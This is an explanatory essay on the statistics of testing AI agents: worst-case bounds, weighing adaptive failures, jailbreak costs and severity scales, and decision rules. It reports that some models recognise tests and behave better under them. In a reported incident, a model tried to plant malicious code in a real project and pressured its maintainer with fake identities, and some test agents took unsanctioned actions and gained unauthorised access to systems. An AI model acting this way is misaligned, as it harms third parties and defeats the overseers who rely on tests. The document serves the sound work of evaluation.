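In the earlier example of the agent that got every gift-card refund wrong, ε is 0.00001, δ is 0.4 and L is 1, so the bound is 9.9 percentage points with n = 1,000. No statistical method can do better, because 1,000 recorded conversations almost never show whether an agent handles gift cards well or badly. Even 29,956 conversations would reduce the bound only to 7.4 points.

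An adaptive tester might simply think of trying a gift card. Srivastava therefore uses a fault with no pattern to discover. The triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs, so every attempt has the same chance ε of hitting one, whatever the tester has learned. The average error in the worst case is then at least

(εL/4) × (1 − nε)

With ε = 0.0001, L = 1 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 0.2 failures per 10,000 conversations. It is much smaller than the passive bound because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in the test. But an error of that size is substantial, about a fifth of the unsafe system's extra failure rate of 1 in 10,000. This bound reaches zero once n is 1/ε, and beyond that it sets no limit.

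A fault that depends on a secret can be common in use yet hidden from adaptive testers. Srivastava describes a system that misbehaves only when an input contains a matching pair of codes, which nobody can produce without a key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, every input in real use could trigger the fault while a tester without the key has almost no chance of finding it. Somebody would probably have to build such a system on purpose.

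These are worst-case results, and they don't show how common such faults are. Most faults have patterns, which is why guided searches like Uesato and colleagues' can find failures much faster than random testing. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive testers can gain on faults less extreme than the scattered ones.

### Systems that recognise tests

A system that behaves better when it detects a test has the kind of fault Srivastava describes, and the trigger is the absence of a test. If the system recognises tests perfectly, ε is zero and δ is close to 1. The passive bound is then about L/4, however many scenarios the tester runs.

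A clean result is also less informative if an unsafe system can recognise even some of the test campaigns. Suppose a campaign has a nominal q1 of 0.9 and a q0 of 0.1, but an unsafe system recognises half of all such campaigns and behaves well throughout them. The true q1 is then 0.45, and a clean campaign shifts the odds only 1.6-fold. If the system recognises eight campaigns out of nine, q1 falls to 0.1, the same as q0, and a clean result provides no evidence of safety. Kaur points out that a positive control won't reveal this problem if the control behaves normally during tests and the real system doesn't.

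Repeating the campaign may not help either. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an unsafe system would recognise, and so pass, every campaign of a certain type. However many of these campaigns find no failure, the odds that the system is unsafe can't fall below 30% of their starting value. If the odds were even at the start, the probability that the system is unsafe would never fall below 23%.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Testers therefore can't assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, although the 96% figure doesn't measure how often it behaved differently or hid something.

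Testers can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it recognized the test, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. The underlying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than AISI expected.

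### An outside review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might have undetected harmful aims. It rates severe and pervasive misalignment of this kind as very unlikely for four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training the models received, and the results of an alignment assessment. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could weaken more than one of the four reasons, because the record of earlier models also depends partly on what testers could observe.

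Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review, which they describe as relatively lightweight, is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In Kaur's terms, nobody has shown that q1 is high, so even a completely clean assessment should shift the odds only modestly.

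Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A misaligned model that can't do much damage is a small risk even if every test misses its misalignment. But that reasoning doesn't apply to a more capable model, even one with the same test results.

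## Weighing one adaptive failure against a high average pass rate

One team that tested the online shop's agent made it break the refund rules on the 60th attempt, while another team's 1,000 random conversations all passed. The shop's owner has to decide how much the one failure should count against the 1,000 passes.

How much one adaptive failure matters depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the agent never breaks the refund rules in any allowed conversation, one counterexample refutes it, however many other conversations the agent passes. If the claim is that the agent breaks the rules less than once in a thousand conversations on average, a failing conversation x adds only P(x) f(x) to the failure rate, where P(x) is the probability that customers have that conversation and f(x) is the probability that the agent fails it. A conversation that occurs once in ten million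 times and that the agent always fails adds a ten-thousandth of the permitted failure rate.

Kaur quantifies the first kind of claim. Suppose a system either can produce a certain harmful output or can't, whatever anyone tries. If the test would wrongly report that output from an incapable system with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 1/ε, or by 100 if ε is 1%. A clean result on random scenarios hardly changes those odds, because a capable system that rarely fails would probably pass too.

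Most of ε comes from the judge. Rerunning a scenario doesn't help much if the judge makes the same mistake every time, so somebody has to check the response itself. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't just exploited a weakness in the scoring.

### One failure in a random sample

Kaur warns against setting that hundredfold shift beside the small shift that a clean test produces in the odds on a failure rate, since the two numbers answer different questions. A fair comparison uses the same two hypotheses for both results. In Kaur's example, a tester runs 520 independent random scenarios. An unsafe system fails at a rate p, and an acceptable one fails half as often. The odds that the system is unsafe are then multiplied by

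no failures: [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^520

one failure: 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^519

The 2 is there because an unsafe system is twice as likely as a safe one to fail any given scenario. The rest of the second formula accounts for the 519 passes, which are evidence that the system is safe.

| Failure rate if unsafe | Failure rate if acceptable | No failures multiplies the odds by | One failure multiplies the odds by |
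|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean result and one failure shift the odds equally far when p is 0.00133, or 1 in 750. The clean result shifts them further than the failure when p is higher, and less when p is lower.

Above twice that rate, 0.00267, a single failure is evidence that the system is acceptable. An unsafe system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five of the 520 scenarios, and an acceptable one would fail two or three, so a system that fails only once looks more like the acceptable one.

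When failures are rare, one failure roughly doubles the odds but can't do more, because the two hypotheses differ only by a factor of two. For a halved rate, the crossing point is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of scenarios, so it falls as the test gets longer. With 100,000 scenarios, it is about 7 in a million.

### A failure the tester went looking for

This arithmetic doesn't apply to the failure on the 60th attempt. The tester chose all 60 conversations, and treating 1 in 60 as the agent's failure rate would overstate it by a factor of 167. What matters is how often this tester finds failures in unsafe systems (q1) and in acceptable ones (q0). After a failure,

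new odds of being unsafe = old odds × q1 / q0

| q1 (unsafe system) | q0 (acceptable system) | Finding a failure multiplies the odds by | Finding none multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.51 |

A failure found by the second tester is almost no evidence that the system is unsafe, because that tester breaks nearly every system. The third tester almost never breaks an acceptable system, so the owner should take any failure that tester finds very seriously. A clean result from the third tester is only mildly reassuring, because they miss half of all unsafe systems.

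The value of q0 depends on what the owner means by "acceptable". If an acceptable agent never fails, q0 is the rate of false reports, and a confirmed failure is close to conclusive evidence that the agent is unacceptable. If an acceptable agent may fail occasionally, q0 can be much higher. Much of the disagreement about adaptive failures comes from different definitions of "acceptable".

### The case that one failure is enough

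Nasr and colleagues say a defence can't count as robust if it fails against even one adaptive attack of the general type they describe, however much effort the attack took.

The tester assumes that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power, following a security tradition that Nasr and colleagues trace to Kerckhoffs in 1883. The result then reflects the strength of the defence and not the limits of one attacker. They make an exception for defences, such as good encryption, that would take more computation to break than current technology can supply, but not for a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours.

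The best argument for this standard is that attackers choose their inputs. A combination lock with four wheels opens for one random guess in 10,000, but someone who can feel each wheel click into place needs at most 40 tries, ten for each wheel. Adding a fifth wheel would make a lucky guess ten times less likely, but that person would need at most ten more tries. A low average failure rate gives similarly weak protection if attackers can tell from a system's responses that they are getting closer to a failure.

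Attackers can also reuse a success. If it costs $1,000 to find a message that gets an undeserved refund, and 10,000 people then copy it, the search costs an average of 10 cents per person. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a publicly available jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked without changes on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Even this standard doesn't make every failure decisive. Nasr and colleagues describe a robust defence in computer security as one that the strongest human attackers can't reliably get past. A single lucky success that nobody can repeat would not show that attackers can reliably get past a defence.

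### The case for counting cost and frequency

The opposing view is that a determined search can break almost any system, so finding a failure provides little information. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* a 100% success rate across frontier models, even though developers have made attacks much harder. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A buyer who rejects every model with a known failure may have no models to choose from.

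Models differ a great deal in how hard they are to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help from four models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. If somebody later breaks Fable 5 for $15,000, Nasr and colleagues' standard would put it in the same category as Gemini 3.1 Pro. That may be right for a threat model that includes well-funded attackers, but it hides the fact that the higher cost would stop many others.

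Failures also differ in how much harm they allow. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, one alleged jailbreak, limited to a narrow area of cybersecurity, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that when Anthropic announced the model's return on 30 June 2026, it proposed an industry scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic argued that some jailbreaks unlock only minor bad behaviour while others make a model much more dangerous, and that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe the difference.

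The proposed scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. SecurityBrief UK reports that it scores a jailbreak on four measures, including how much capability it gives an attacker and how broad that gain is. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, writes that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

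Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale on which a narrow jailbreak would score low. The argument still holds, because a government that responds to every jailbreak the same way will overreact to some or underreact to others.

### Facts that change a failure's weight

Both sides could agree on more if they knew certain facts about the failure. For a weakness that people can exploit repeatedly, a simple formula combines most of these facts:

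expected loss before repair = attempts per day × chance of success × loss per success × days until repair

Suppose the shop has 10,000 ordinary conversations a day, and each wrongful refund costs $50. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ordinary failures cost $50 a day. Then a message that gets a wrongful refund 90% of the time appears on a forum, and 20 people a day try it. This weakness costs $900 a day, for a total of $2,700 if the shop fixes it in three days and $81,000 if the fix takes 90 days.

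To estimate how often the failure happens, the tester should run the failing scenario again, say 20 times, and leave out the original run, since the search selected it because it failed. If the agent fails 18 of the 20 new runs, the scenario reliably triggers the failure. If it passes all 20, the original failure may still have been real, but the tester can be 95% confident that it happens in less than 14% of runs of that scenario.

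Other people can repeat the test only if they know how it worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends recording details such as the definition of success, the software version and settings, and what the attacker could access or change. It also says the definition of success should depend on the type of harm. Instructions for a dangerous activity may be harmful only if they are correct and usable, whereas harassing text can be harmful in itself.

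The tester should also find out how far the failure transfers. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, uses a transfer ratio, which compares an attack's success on a new model with its success on the original one. For the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed, the ratio was about 0.18. The shop's owner would care more about transfer between scenarios, because a failure that occurs with only one discontinued kettle matters much less than one that occurs across the whole catalogue. The team could change the product, the price or the customer's language, one at a time, and count how many versions still produce the failure.

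The number of attempts depends on how hard the failure is to find and what access it requires. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who can see its output probabilities, and those who see only its text. The shop's customers are in the last group, so they probably couldn't discover a weakness that can only be found by inspecting the model's internals. But once somebody publishes it, they may be able to use it, however hard it was to find.

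Ease of repair can matter as much as severity, as the difference between $2,700 and $81,000 shows. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists severity, transferability, scalability and patchability among the factors to consider before publishing details of a weakness, and notes that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A shop that runs its own agent can change it in an afternoon, but blocking only the exact wording of one message will leave variations of that message working. The team should test any repair on variations that it didn't use in the design.

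### How many users are attackers

Even with all these facts, choosing between two systems can depend on a quantity that testing doesn't measure. Suppose the shop can buy either of two agents:

| | Fails in ordinary conversations | Fails when attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.01% | 50% |
| Agent B | 0.1% | 1% |

A is more likely than B to pass all 1,000 conversations in a test of ordinary use (90% compared with 37%). But B does better in an adversarial test, where it takes an average of 100 attacks to make it fail, compared with two for A.

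If a share a of all conversations are attacks, the failure rates in use are

A: (1 − a) × 0.0001 + a × 0.5

B: (1 − a) × 0.001 + a × 0.01

These are equal when a = 0.0009/0.4909, or about 1 in 545. A fails less often overall only if attacks are rarer than that.

| Share of conversations that are attacks | A's failures per 10,000 | B's failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
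| 1 in 545 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 51 | 10.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 501 | 19 |

When one conversation in 100 is an attack, attackers cause nearly all of A's failures. B's failure rate hardly changes over most of the table, so the owner can predict it without knowing much about who the customers are.

The owner probably doesn't know a and can't get it from public data. Even a large collection of real attackers' queries would not show how common attacks are at this shop. The 50% and 1% are also uncertain, because more skilled attackers would raise both.

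Comparing both agents at the same value of a may also be too generous to A. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is an attack, A fails 6 times in 10,000 and B about 10 times. But half of the attacks on A succeed, and people who get a refund this way will try again and tell their friends. If that raises the share of attacks on A to 1 in 250, A will fail 21 times in 10,000, about twice as often as B.

### Three ways to decide

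An owner who has to choose without knowing a can use one of several rules from decision theory. They can recommend different agents.

The first rule is to minimise expected loss. The owner assigns probabilities to different values of a and chooses the agent with the lower average loss. Both failure rates are linear in a, so if every failure causes the same loss, only the average value of a matters. Say the owner thinks there is a 90% chance that a is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that a fraud ring will raise it to 1 in 50. The average is about 1 in 480, so the owner should choose B, although A would probably turn out to be better.

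The threshold falls if failures under attack cost more. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary wrongful refund, A is the better choice only when fewer than 1 in 5,445 conversations are attacks.

The main objection to expected loss is that the answer can depend on a guess. Few shop owners could justify putting the chance of a fraud ring at 10% rather than 8%, but at 8% the average would fall to about 1 in 590, and A would be the better choice.

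Under maximin, we choose the agent with the best worst case, so we don't need these probabilities. If a could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case for both agents is that every conversation is an attack. A then passes 50% of the time and B passes 99%, so we choose B. Nasr and colleagues use a similar standard, judging a defence only by how it does against strong attackers.

But a shop whose customers are all attackers is unrealistic, and planning for it can lead to bad choices. A third agent might fail in 0.9% of all conversations, attacks or not. It ranks above B under maximin because its worst-case failure rate is 0.9%, compared with 1% for B. In a shop with hardly any attackers, though, the third agent would fail nine times as often as B.

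The owner can make maximin more sensible by setting a realistic upper limit on a, which is another way of choosing an uncertainty set. A is the maximin choice if the limit is below 1 in 545, and B is the maximin choice if it is higher.

Minimax regret uses a different comparison. For each value of a, an agent's regret is its failure rate minus that of the best agent available, and the owner chooses the agent whose largest regret is smallest. With no limit on a, this rule also chooses B. With a limit of 1 in 400, the two rules disagree:

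| | Highest failure rate, per 10,000 | Largest regret, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 13.5 | 3.3 |
| Agent B | 10.2 | 9.0 |

B is the maximin choice because its highest failure rate is lower. Minimax regret leads to A instead, because an owner who bought B could have avoided 9 failures in 10,000 by buying A if there were no attackers, while an owner who bought A could have avoided at most 3.3 in 10,000 by buying B. In this example, A remains the minimax regret choice as long as attacks make up less than about 1 in 273 conversations.

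A well-known objection is that the choice can depend on an option the owner doesn't want. Suppose the limit is 1 in 275. The largest regrets are 8.9 for A and 9.0 for B, so the owner chooses A. Then agent C becomes available, which never fails when attacked but fails 10.1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. C slightly outperforms B when attacks are at their most common, which raises A's largest regret to 9.11. B's is still 9.0 and C's is 9.1, so the owner switches from A to B even though the only change was the addition of C, which the owner won't buy.

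None of these rules accounts for repair. If A's failures under attack mostly come from one weakness, and fixing it lowers A's failure rate under attack to 1%, A will be at least as good as B whatever the share of attackers. The owner therefore has reason to check whether such a repair is possible before choosing a decision rule.

### Turning one incident into a rate

In July 2026, AISI had to interpret a serious failure that it hadn't been looking for. It was testing whether AI agents could find protected data in a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found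 no evidence of real-world harm.

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent.

One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't fully independent. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's limits. AISI said it couldn't yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other contexts.

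#### Replaying the decision

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably the failure recurred. They restarted the task from a summary written just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Such summaries replace an agent's history when it gets too long. A simulator with no internet access generated the outside world's responses, and a language model judged whether the agent continued the attack.

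The researchers also added facts to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. They tested nine versions, with between 0 and 16 added facts, and ran each model 25 times on each version. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 added facts, so its probability of continuing from that point was at least 89%, with 95% confidence. When the summary also included a section telling the model not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

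When questioned separately about the situation, however, Mythos 5 often said that an attack would harm a real person, even with versions of the summary from which it went on to attack. A test made up of such questions would have produced a high pass rate and missed the problem.

The replay starts after the model has already found the maintainer and prepared the attack, so it measures only the second factor in

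chance of an attack = chance of reaching that point × chance of continuing from it

If a model reached that point in one task in 1,000, it would attack in at most 0.1% of tasks, even if it always continued.

#### A hundred new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also used 100 new simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was specific to one network and one maintainer. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity challenge and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge.

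| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The incident was clearly not a fluke. But these 100 scenarios are a fixed hard set designed to recreate the conditions of the failure, so 60% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks strangers in ordinary use. Estimating that rate would require knowing how often such conditions occur, which we can't learn by running more replays.

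Replays also can't show what a model would do if it were certain that the consequences were real. A model may attack more readily if it thinks its target is fake, or hold back if it suspects that its alignment is being tested. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret.

Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and newer Anthropic models considered it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the drop from 60% to 1% or less came from better alignment or better recognition of tests.

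The low attack rates call for the same caution as any other result with few failures. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task, so its 0% attack rate might not hold where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its history in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often in longer runs.

The first replay also differed from the incident. The original summary misleadingly described real people as "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones in all their experiments. If anything, this change should have made an attack less likely, so it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking.

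#### Choosing a denominator

Records of past runs can show how often a failure has happened, although the rate depends heavily on which runs count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

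Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

| Transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First search of cybersecurity tests | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Signs of internet access | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
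| Everything scanned | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is more than 2,500 times the lowest, and all three come from essentially the same incidents. The larger denominators include many transcripts in which the model had little or no opportunity to attack a real system. In all four incidents, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access when it was actually online. Someone planning another cybersecurity test would learn most from the failure rate in runs where the model was misinformed in this way, and even the 141,000 transcripts may include many runs where it wasn't.
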